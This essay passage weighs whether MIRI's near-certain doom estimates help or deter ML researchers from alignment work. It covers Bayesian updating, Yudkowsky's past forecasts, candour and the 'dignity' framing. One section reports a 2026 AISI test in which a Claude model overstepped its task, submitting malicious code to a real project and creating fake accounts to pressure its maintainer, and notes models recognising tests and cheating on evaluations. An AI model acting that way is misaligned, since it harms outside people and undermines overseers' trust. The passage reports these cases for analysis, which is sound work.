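Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events afterwards. The pair had been writing about alignment since long before modern language models. According to the essay, they foresaw neither these models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, yet they now say their views were always compatible with both. This would be a serious failing, but the essay quotes none of their older predictions, so readers can't check the charge there. Barnett and colleagues also compare the pair's method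 to theology, because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that don't exist and leaves no room for partial solutions. ML researchers make progress almost entirely through partial solutions, so ruling them out may be what makes the position feel most like fatalism to these researchers.

The journalist Sigal Samuel offers a less hostile explanation. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, she compares the dispute to the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. She trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh opposing arguments, but she struggled to take both of these views seriously at the same time. She concluded that each was a worldview, with its own assumptions, values and ways of interpreting evidence, and that both camps fit awkward facts into what they already believe. For example, chatbots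 continued to flatter some users into delusion after companies had tried to stop it. MIRI sees this as a failure to control what a system wants, whereas someone who thinks of AI as normal technology sees a fault that needs more work.

### A worked example of how evidence moves each side

People can also look immovable when they are responding to evidence correctly. In a simplified example, doom follows if and only if alignment is hard. A pessimist puts the chance of doom at 99 percent and a sceptic puts it at 5 percent. Both then learn of a result that is three times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each should divide their odds of doom by three.

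The pessimist's odds of doom fall from 99:1 to 33:1, a probability of about 97 percent, and the sceptic's fall from 1:19 to 1:57, or about 2 percent. Both have moved by the same amount, about 1.6 bits of log odds. But to the sceptic, the pessimist seems almost certain of doom even after seeing good evidence against it, while to the pessimist, the sceptic seems never to have taken the danger seriously. The table shows what happens as more results of the same strength arrive.

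| Independent results | Pessimist's chance of doom | Sceptic's chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 5% |
| 1 | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 55.0% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 28.9% | 0.02% |

Five such results would bring the pessimist's estimate well below 50 percent. Someone who began at 99.5 percent, Yudkowsky's figure, would be at about 45 percent. So a near-certain estimate isn't unfalsifiable in itself, and a modest research programme could overturn it with results this strong.

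The results have to be independent, and in practice they often aren't. Five companies that train similar models by similar methods and find them all polite have something closer to one result than five. The two sides also disagree about the factor of three. If the pessimist thinks friendly behaviour is only 1.1 times as likely when alignment is easy as when it is hard, it takes 49 independent observations to get below 50 percent. A critic who wants to know whether MIRI's leaders respond to evidence would learn more by asking them for this ratio before an experiment than by watching whether their p(doom) changes afterward.

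### What would change MIRI's mind

MIRI's leaders say they could become more optimistic, and Soares once did, after seeing influential people cooperate at the Puerto Rico conference. But he gave no rule for how many percentage points a given amount of cooperation should shift his estimate, and an ML researcher couldn't have produced that evidence in a laboratory.

*AGI Ruin* points to technical findings that would contradict it, such as a general method for giving a system particular aims or for checking which aims it has. But Yudkowsky doubts that good behaviour in weak systems carries over to powerful ones, so any demonstration with today's models is open to the objection that the models were too weak. He also thinks better tools for seeing inside a model would not be enough, since they wouldn't stop a less careful laboratory from going ahead.

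So he has indicated the kind of finding that would count, but not how good it would have to be, in which systems, or by when. In a checkable version, developers might train some of twenty models to hide a goal, and auditors who don't know which ones would have to classify at least eighteen correctly. The result would have to hold for three generations of increasingly capable models. If MIRI said in advance that this would lower its estimate from 99 to 90 percent, researchers would have a target and critics would have a test. Without such a commitment, a researcher can reasonably suspect that MIRI would explain away any success.

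The Mechanize founders aren't much more precise. They imply that some findings would trouble them, most clearly AI systems plotting to kill everyone, but they don't say how often that would have to happen or in what kind of test.

### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

When an estimate has no derivation, its credibility depends on who gives it. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's forecasts. He wrote most of it after the April post, which he took to mean that AI had "a virtually 100% chance of killing everyone". He worried that newcomers would adopt this belief out of respect for Yudkowsky. He also thought extreme estimates could make people concerned about AI seem irrational or cultish, which would hurt recruitment.

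He considers two of his examples fairly clear failures. Until at least 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute designed a programming language for this purpose, called Flare, and promised it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

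Garfinkel's other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power finding a few deep insights and building an AI that rapidly improved itself. When Hanson pressed him, he allowed that economic output might grow by a factor of up to 10²⁰ in little more than a week once the AI had nanotechnology. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had given more weight. But Hanson also praised a project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, when the arguments still had large gaps, and that he relied too heavily on a mathematical theory of rational choice. After reading the comments, Garfinkel said he might drop the example about rational choice. Finally, he complains that Yudkowsky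 had never publicly taken this record into account.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky, and gave even odds that he would have to correct something. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel answered that few twenty-year-olds start an organisation because they expect a new technology to kill everyone soon. He found that prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one.

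An alignment researcher objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had produced many of the field's founding ideas, and that for this kind of work "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People who never make large claims have no failures to dig up. The researcher proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, for example by reading 90 percent as 45 percent, while still taking his picture of the problem seriously. This is a good defence of his arguments but not of his probability estimates, since the researcher treated it as common ground that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident and that nobody should adopt his literal probabilities.

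Many people judge the person making an argument long before they look at old forecasts. A commenter under the April post wrote that his brother had decided not to worry about AI because he saw Yudkowsky as a respected "alarmist" who gave off "culty" and "obviously wrong" vibes. The brother's main examples were Roko's basilisk, a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it, and the AI-box experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement and kept the conversations private. The brother concluded that the community's arguments weren't worth his time.

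This is the reaction Garfinkel feared, but the story is second-hand and is about one man, whom the commenter didn't identify as an ML researcher. The man also seems to have objected to Yudkowsky's general reputation, since his brother mentioned neither a probability nor the post.

### The April post's claims in 2026

The April post makes a few claims that events could support or contradict, although Yudkowsky gave no dates for them. He expected interpretability, Olah's field, to produce at best a speculative warning of deception, and he expected managers to carry on anyway. He also said that humanity wouldn't try very hard to solve alignment.

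Some of the most striking evidence of AI misbehaviour in 2026 came from observing a model's actions. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For example, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

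This warning was based on observed misconduct, and the response was better than in Yudkowsky's story. The institute published a report, stopped enabling internet access by default and investigated further, and Anthropic published its own analysis. But the incident neither strengthens nor weakens the claim about interpretability, because the misconduct was open and found in transcripts, whereas the story was about a hidden plan found by looking inside a system.

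Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bears on that claim more directly. In it, the company argues that severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training exercises, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

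The independent evaluator METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

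Four and a half years after the post, outside experts still couldn't confirm the goals of a leading company's models. Yudkowsky's low expectations of interpretability have held up so far in that respect. His claim about effort is too vague to score. Anthropic's 186-page report, parts of which outsiders reviewed, shows some effort, but he never said how much would count as trying very hard.

Each camp can also find support in the cyber test. The Mechanize founders expect developers to notice faults and correct them in later versions, and the institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often. MIRI would stress that nobody had asked for the attacks. The newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. Until somebody separates these explanations, the improvement is weaker evidence for the founders' view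 than it seems.

The Mechanize founders' argument also depends on developers having time to learn from mistakes. They expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems are strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over. AI could shorten that period by speeding up AI research, a possibility discussed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

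Jurkovic and colleagues' reason for calling the risk low suggests a way to tell the two views apart before any catastrophe. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, MIRI should expect evaluators to become less reassuring as capabilities grow. The Mechanize founders should expect evaluators to keep finding low risk and to attribute it increasingly to training and safeguards. Neither side has said in advance how many favourable or unfavourable reviews would change its mind.

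## The case that stating near-certainty is honest and shows conviction

People can learn what a speaker believes from a stated probability, even if nobody can check it. If Yudkowsky and Soares really think extinction is almost certain, saying so is honest, and an ML researcher is better off hearing it than a milder figure chosen to avoid offence. Some of their defenders also argue that open conviction persuades people better than caution does. The two claims need separate evidence, because an honest speaker can still put listeners off.

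### What goes wrong when people soften their estimates

Suppose two of ten specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent and the other eight put it at 20 percent, for an average of 35 percent. If the two pessimists say 30 percent to seem reasonable, the average falls to 22 percent, which misleads outsiders who rely on it about what specialists think and can mislead the specialists about each other's views.

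In the April post, Yudkowsky rejected comforting lies because nobody would trust the liars once a real chance of survival appeared. He also thought that in the most likely futures where humanity survives, it survives partly because people talked openly, even though some listeners may have panicked. He offered no evidence for this.

Soares makes a related argument in MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. Soares thinks people found it suspicious that anyone who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, and he writes that listeners "can often tell when you're being fishy". A friend who helped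 draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares concedes that the bill's failure is consistent with both views.

Softening an estimate can also hide a premise that others could dispute. In a discussion under the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, someone replying on MIRI's behalf said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time. An ML researcher who hears only the call for a halt can't challenge this pessimism about alignment, even though ML researchers are good at judging whether a technical method will work.

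This is a good argument for publishing one's reasons, but a weaker one for publishing a number. An ML researcher can examine the 43 claims in *AGI Ruin*, but the figure of 99.5 percent contains no reasoning to examine. A person can also decline to state a probability, as Yudkowsky often does, without deceiving anyone.

Several people who didn't share Yudkowsky's certainty were still glad he had published the April post. One commenter thought he might be overconfident but found his advice against forcing oneself to believe in success "really sane and healthy". Another, who had worked in public relations, expected the post to harm some readers psychologically and to make dealings with outsiders harder, but thought it was worth writing because they valued honest statements of belief. They warned that people outside the rationalist community don't value radical honesty nearly as much. A third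 hesitated to call the post "candid" because it had taken them a long time to work out whether Yudkowsky meant it.

### MIRI's decision to put communication first

MIRI turned this preference for candour into a strategy in 2023 and explained it in the update published in January 2024. Its first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its second was to share its view of the situation with a broad audience, mainly to support the first. It expected to give research, its third objective, less priority than the other two. MIRI saw candid communication as a way to open unfamiliar ideas to discussion, and it called honesty "a good default".

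MIRI said it made the change because it had lost more of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had responded better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. In it, he wrote that many non-specialists had already surprised MIRI by reacting sensibly when they first heard about the risk. As a result, MIRI found the situation "a little less bleak" than a year earlier.

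The update is weaker evidence about ML researchers. MIRI saw them taking extinction more seriously, but it called the public statements by Hinton and Bengio pivotal and didn't credit its own candour. It also named the release of ChatGPT as a likely cause of the wider change in opinion. ChatGPT came out between the April post and the TIME article, so the order of events doesn't show how much MIRI's bluntness contributed.

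Lisa Thiergart's dissent from the strategy suggests that technical arguments might work better on a technical audience. She thought the debate lacked strong ones, ideally based on experiments, for government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in the laboratories. She considered this a more serious gap than the one in public communication based on philosophical arguments.

One commenter under the update saw a danger in staking so much on the claim that alignment is very hard. If alignment then appeared to progress, even if the progress was illusory, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Someone who replied accepted the risk, arguing that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if genuine progress proves it wrong, people should trust it less on other subjects too.

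That answer is principled, but MIRI's candour has limits in practice. The person replying for MIRI pointed out that Yudkowsky's TED talk and TIME article present alignment as an unsolved problem without explaining exactly how hard he thinks it is.

Candour may be easiest to believe when it concerns one's own failures. An institute gains little by admitting that its research won't be ready in time, so listeners have less reason to suspect an ulterior motive. On another forum, a reader of the update praised the "impressive epistemic humility" it must have taken for one of the original alignment organisations to change course.

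### Conviction without claiming that the matter is obvious

Soares advises others to state the danger as they see it, without sounding ashamed. He says this advice concerns the content of what people say, and he grants that seeming arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, he approved of telling someone, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death", if the speaker believes it. He disapproved of people who think the danger is substantial but argue that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention. Another participant agreed with him on this point, saying that many people have learned to ignore appeals to small chances of enormous harm and regard them as a trick.

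The advice doesn't depend on having a high estimate of doom. One commenter rejected the thesis that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence but strongly agreed with the advice. The commenter thought people should work out which position they can defend with confidence, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it, and then state it without embarrassment. Soares thinks people concerned about AI lose their audience by arguing over whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent. He would rather they said plainly that building superintelligence with so little understanding of it is reckless.

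Buck Shlegeris, who runs the alignment organisation Redwood Research, agreed that speakers should be comfortable with their views but objected to treating a belief as obvious when the audience disputes it. Listeners may then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid or is an ideologue, and they feel less free to ask for reasons. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to be condescending or to feign certainty. The objection matters for ML researchers because they already have opinions about how neural networks behave and would want to argue.

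### Experiments on confidence and sacrifice

Psychologists have found that people often take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, showed participants two fictional financial advisers' forecasts of whether stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate probabilities that matched how often the stocks rose. The other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more. If ML researchers respond the same way, they will be more impressed by someone who puts the chance of doom at 99.5 percent than by someone who puts it at 60 percent.

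Confidence hurts a speaker's credibility when the speaker turns out to be wrong. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which participants judged witnesses who had made an error in their testimony. Witnesses who had been confident about the mistaken part lost more credibility than those who had been unsure of it, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible than a more confident one. Participants apparently cared whether a witness's confidence matched what the witness knew.

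This finding suggests that Yudkowsky's conviction should be most persuasive to people who don't know about his failed early forecasts, and that he should lose less credibility over guesses he had hedged. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, makes nearly this defence in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post. He recalls Yudkowsky offering opinions about which kind of AI would succeed "with a sort of casual shrug", while being confident only about the final outcome. But listeners who remember the guesses and forget that he hedged them will judge him as a confident witness who was wrong.

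Making a sacrifice for a belief can also persuade others. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, studied a campaign for home solar panels in 58 American towns with 1.4 million residents. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the campaign recruited 62.8 percent more households than those who hadn't.

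The organisers chose whether to install panels, so those who did may already have been keener campaigners. To deal with this, the researchers also ran three randomised survey experiments with a total of 1,805 participants, and the effect appeared again. The effect worked through what participants thought the organiser believed about solar panels.

MIRI's leaders have made sacrifices of this kind, such as Soares's decision to stop paying into his retirement account, so it is hard to dismiss their pessimism as a pose. However, the successful organisers had put panels on their own roofs, which is what they asked others to do. Soares's decision shows that he expects disaster, but it doesn't show that alignment research is worth an ML researcher's time. MIRI's move away from such research, and Yudkowsky's remark that he was trying a little less hard, might even suggest the opposite. Tsimerman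 is more like the organisers, since he gave up mathematical research for AI safety.

None of these experiments studied ML researchers. Most participants also had no expertise in stock forecasts, court testimony or solar panels, so they had little to go on except the speaker. An ML researcher can compare what Yudkowsky says about training with their own experience of it, so his manner probably matters less to them.

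### Sincerity and accuracy

Even someone fully convinced that Yudkowsky is sincere has learned only a limited amount about the danger. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of doom at 5 percent. She thinks a sincere person in his position would reach near-certainty 60 percent of the time if doom is coming and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. At first she also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he is posing and would predict doom whether or not it is coming. His prediction is then about 1.23 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't, which raises her estimate to about 6 percent. If his sacrifices fully convince her that he is sincere, the ratio becomes 2 and her estimate rises to about 9.5 percent, the highest that proof of his sincerity can take it.

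Yudkowsky's near-certainty doesn't change a reader's estimate if she thinks someone of his temperament would reach it whether or not it was warranted. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), David Shariatmadari wrote in the Guardian that Yudkowsky's prediction of more than 99 percent could come from "hysterical monomania" or from having studied the subject unusually closely. A sincere person could have arrived at it in either way, so a reader has to examine the arguments to tell which.

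Conviction may still make people more willing to listen to the arguments. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that when he was helping to award AI grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected groups. MIRI answered that it offered "moral clarity". Alexander describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused, so a group without those doubts stands out.

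### Readers who changed their plans

The April post moved some people to act. One reader wrote that the post and a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, had "finally convinced" them to try to solve alignment. They had found part of the report's strategy unworkable and concluded that nobody knew what to do. Asked about their plans, they said they would spend four days thinking about alignment to see whether they could make progress, probably starting with how to formalise human values. They lived in Europe, knew of no suitable organisations there, and expected the work to remain a hobby.

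Another reader reported the same experience and decided to "somewhat radically re-orient my life". A third had decided not to leave the problem to the experts and said the post hadn't been demotivating. A fourth found the thought of dying soon more motivating than a well-paid job, but added that they would probably "go into art or something" if the probability of success were literally zero. The post therefore encouraged this reader only because they didn't take Yudkowsky's "0%" at face value.

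These replies show that extreme pessimism can attract people to alignment, but not how often it does. The first reader was answering someone who disliked the post and had asked why people voted for it, so the question invited favourable replies. None of the four described themselves as an ML researcher, and a plan announced in a comment may never lead to a published result.

Another participant in the thread thought Yudkowsky was extremely good at capturing attention but "terrible at getting people to do what he wants". If so, he could make many people care about alignment and still be disappointed by the research they chose to do.

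### Scientists who endorsed the book

Well-known scientists endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* despite a title blunter than most authors would risk. Soares took this as strong evidence that people are ready to hear about the danger, though most of the endorsements are more guarded than the title. The table draws on the book's endorsements page and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*.

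| Endorser | Field | What the endorsement says about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning | Exploring these possibilities brings critical risks to light |
| Bart Selman | Computer science | The book is an important starting point for discussing AI |
| Scott Aaronson | Theoretical computer science | Everyone should read the book and debate its ideas |
| Max Tegmark | Physics | The competition to build such machines is a "suicide race" |
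| George Church | Genetics | Humanity can and should stop superhuman AI from killing everyone |
| Bruce Schneier | Computer security | The risks are "very real" |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | Advanced AI "could pose" existential risks |

None of the seven gives a probability, and only Tegmark and Church write as though they accept something close to the thesis. Mowshowitz relays readers' comments that the authors put humanity's chance of survival at roughly 0.5 to 2 percent. He strongly supports the book, but in his *Book Review* even he would add "probably" before "dies". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book but said he was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction.

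The endorsers who knew the most about AI had mostly made up their minds beforehand. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, published before the book came out, lists Selman, Tegmark and Aaronson among people already on record as seriously worried about AI smarter than humans. Selman was a principal investigator at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on alignment. Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The endorsements that surprised MIRI came from people like Bernanke and from national security professionals. Soares's team approached about seven of these professionals, and five gave strong praise.

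The response was much weaker among ML researchers. Soares reports that "most people who work in AI declined to comment". He doesn't say how many he asked or why they declined, and some may have been busy or worried about their employers. His team tried to keep a table of all its requests, but it soon "devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate the acceptance rate in each field. Still, the book's bluntness seems to have lost it the least support among people with no professional stake in AI.

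Aaronson is the best example of a computer scientist who changed his mind, and he describes how in a blog post about the book. Around 2008 he agreed with most of his colleagues that Yudkowsky's worries were comically premature. By 2025 he wanted governments to be much more cautious about AI, and he regretted that it had taken both "empirical reality" and good writing to persuade him. By then, AI systems had begun to lie in pursuit of goals and cheat on evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned.

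He remained "not nearly as confident" of doom as the authors. He doubted that an AI's goals are as independent of its abilities as they claim, and he suspected that practical bottlenecks would slow an AI trying to cover the earth in self-replicating machines. But he thought someone who agreed with only a quarter of the book would still want more caution. The authors' certainty didn't stop him from taking the argument seriously. However, he credits events and clear explanation for his change of mind, and never mentions their certainty as a reason.

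In the comments, Aaronson recalled asking Yudkowsky's circle in 2008 what they wanted him to do about the danger if they were right. He still considers that a fair question for the time. By 2025 he thought it had straightforward answers, including more regulation and more alignment research, although Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity should not yet be attempting that research.

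## The case that hopelessness gives researchers a reason to stay away

A researcher can decide not to work on alignment because she believes everything MIRI says about the danger. She might conclude that her effort could hardly change the outcome, or find the subject too painful to think about every working day. Or she might agree that the answer is to halt AI development, which leaves an ML researcher with no obvious technical job. In each case she already believes MIRI, so proof that its leaders are sincere wouldn't change her decision.

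Most ML researchers have never worked on alignment, so they can easily stay away by continuing their current work. People notice when a well-known alignment researcher loses hope and leaves, but nobody records it when a computer vision researcher reads a gloomy post, briefly considers switching to alignment and decides against it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who were already worried about AI, or from experiments on other subjects.

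### The value of research at long odds

Yudkowsky describes humanity's position with a "logistic success curve", which gives the chance of survival for each value of the log odds. The curve is S-shaped, almost level where survival is very unlikely or nearly certain and steepest at even odds. If *x* is the natural logarithm of the odds, the chance of survival is *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and the slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*). Progress that raises *x* by a small amount therefore raises the chance of survival by about that amount times *p*(1 − *p*).

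At even odds the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At a 1 percent chance of survival it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the same small unit of progress raises the chance of survival about 25 times less. For a full bit of progress the ratio is only about 17, because the curve gets steeper as the chance rises from 1 percent and flatter as it rises from 50 percent.

| Researcher's estimate of doom | Slope, *p*(1 − *p*) | Value of a small step, compared with even odds |
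|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0050 | 2% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 19% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4% |
| 99.5% | 0.0050 | 2% |

The table is symmetrical, so someone who is almost sure of survival has as little reason to work on alignment as someone who is almost sure of doom. Suppose an ML researcher puts the chance of doom at 5 percent. If an argument moves her to 50 percent, she will value alignment research about five times as much. If it moves her to 95 percent, she will value it the same as she did at 5 percent. At 99.5 percent, Yudkowsky's figure, she will value it about a tenth as much as she did at 5 percent. On this calculation, a campaign to recruit researchers would do best to convince them that the outcome is uncertain.

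The calculation assumes that a year of her work shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the odds are. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, a year's work probably shifts them less, which weakens the case for joining. But if hardly anyone is doing useful work, as he also thinks, one more capable person might shift them much more than she would in a crowded field. Either effect could easily be larger than a factor of 25, and nobody has measured either one.

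Few people fully accept someone else's estimate. Suppose she sees a 90 percent chance that Yudkowsky is right and the probability of survival is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that he is wrong and it is 50 percent. The average slope is then about 0.026, about 26 times what it would be if she were sure he was right. Nearly all of that value comes from the case in which he is wrong. A modest doubt about the pessimists is therefore enough to make research worthwhile again, and she should favour projects that would help if they are mistaken. This comes close to planning around a convenient assumption, which Yudkowsky warns against, but she avoids that error if she still includes the 90 percent case in her calculations.

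### What the log-odds measure can and can't do

Yudkowsky's dignity points are meant for people who find this calculation discouraging. The points don't change the calculation, but they do change how the work feels. Each doubling of the odds of survival counts the same however low the odds are, so people who think survival is very unlikely can still see themselves making progress.

Yudkowsky began working less hard once survival seemed almost impossible to him, because effort makes less difference when the odds are that low. A machine learning researcher who has never worked on alignment could reason the same way and decide not to start.

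*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* says that without such a substitute goal, pessimists might spend all day in bed, or give up alignment and spend a big technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. A reader compared the post's advice to the attitude of soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath without persuading themselves that a miracle is coming. But many ML researchers can take a better-paid job at a big technology company, while soldiers in a lost battle usually can't leave for other work.

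One commenter under the April post saw a further problem with measuring progress in log odds. In plain probability, it makes sense for pessimists to concentrate on the cases where their model is wrong and the odds are really near the middle, because effort counts most there. In log odds, effort counts equally everywhere, so a pessimist who uses that measure can miss one of the best reasons to carry on.

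Very high stakes are another reason. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, which credits the idea to the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that even if humanity is probably doomed, trying hard to save it has enormous expected utility ("EU"), the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a researcher's career raises the natural log odds of survival by 0.0001, and only the eight billion people alive today are counted, the career saves 200,000 lives in expectation at a 50 percent chance of survival. At a 1 percent chance, it saves about 7,900, which is far more than a doctor could hope to save.

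The argument depends on the figure of 0.0001, which is invented. A researcher who thinks her career would move the log odds by a millionth would expect to save about 79 people at 1 percent, and she might do as much good in medical imaging. Many people also distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. So pessimism about the odds is a poor reason to stay away for someone who really chooses her work by expected lives saved, but a much better one for someone who, like most scientists, wants a fair chance of seeing a project succeed.

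### Objections to the "dignity" framing

In the most prominent reply to the April post, a commenter called AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds, making dignity the goal is emotionally "tantamount to giving up". They doubted they would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted to live in, and they thought the post would push people towards "ineffective doomerism". They also complained that its attitude was the opposite of that of the hero in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

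In reply, one commenter defended the post's request that people work on problems as they really are, using the example of a person who decides early in life to build a time machine. As the project comes to look hopeless, this person has to keep imagining that time travel is possible just to have a plan. They would do better to lower their ambitions and invent a flying car. But for an ML researcher, the obvious equivalent of the flying car is a subject other than alignment, so the example is also quite a good argument for leaving alignment.

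Jeffrey Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but thought "death with dignity" was the wrong name for it. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. Limiting the damage is tempting for a player who is far behind but almost always ends in defeat, so a good player works out which unlikely draws would win and prepares for one of them. In AI, this might mean looking for alignment methods that could work, finding exceptionally talented researchers, or slowing the race between developers. Ladish wanted to keep hope as a motive while admitting that the odds were bad, and he said that thinking about a wonderful future helped him get up in the morning.

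Readers pointed out that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People who bet on the ways they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. For example, someone who thinks buying time is the only hope might do something reckless to get it. Another reader expected that a hundred people following Ladish's advice independently would work at cross-purposes. Ladish replied that he worried more about people not trying to make good plans than about people making dangerous ones. He was very confident that the dignity framing was counterproductive for him, but not very confident that his replacement would suit people in general.

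In the same discussion under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a participant defending the idea of outs, apparently Ladish himself, reported talking the day before to "a leading alignment researcher" who had become less motivated because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. The participant was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was. This is about the closest the discussion comes to direct evidence, and it is a second-hand report about one unnamed person already in the field. It is better evidence about the morale of alignment researchers than about ML researchers who might have joined them.

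Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to dignity points themselves that month in *Emotionally Confronting a Probably-Doomed World: Against Motivation Via Dignity Points*. He thought people should draw their motivation from what they care about, such as the people they love, and not from a score that stands in for it. His objection applies to any such substitute, so renaming dignity "heroism", as another commenter proposed, wouldn't answer it. But the substitute exists because caring directly about survival can be paralysing when survival looks impossible, so Turner's advice works for people who can care about something they expect to lose and keep working.

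Bensinger liked both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought the post helped people who might lose sight of reality by refusing to think about death, and the reply helped people who might lose motivation by aiming to die with dignity. He advised readers to try several attitudes and keep the one that worked for them, because minds differ a lot. He wouldn't have recommended the dignity framing to everyone doing good work on the long-term future. In another discussion, somebody suggested publishing instructions for a browser tool that would replace "dignity" with a sillier word for readers who found it upsetting.

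Another commenter suggested that people could adopt the two framings one after the other. The commenter had needed a period of mourning and acceptance, which they remembered as being in October 2017, but didn't think that mood suited daily work. They expected that many people, after absorbing the post's warnings against wishful thinking, would work better day to day by thinking about outs.

This is sensible advice for people who have already decided to work on the problem. They will spend years on it and can try different ways of staying motivated. An ML researcher who comes across the title on social media has no reason to try several attitudes towards the problem. She can close the page and go back to her own research, so the first framing she sees may be the only one.

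### When the subject is too painful

Someone can accept that alignment research is worth doing and still be unable to face it. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* says that events in April 2022 made many people much more pessimistic. Its author responded at the time with a shorter guide, advising readers to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and avoid rash or unilateral action. The author still stands by this advice but no longer thinks it fully addresses "the utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everyone and everything within a decade or two.

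A commenter on *A request to keep pessimistic AI posts actionable* argues that despair, resignation and generalised anxiety are probably the least useful responses to a threat that people have to meet together, because they are associated with waiting passively for disaster. The commenter compares them to an animal playing dead, which may cause a predator to lose interest but doesn't help against most other dangers. The commenter considers it acceptable to frighten people as long as they also have something to do.

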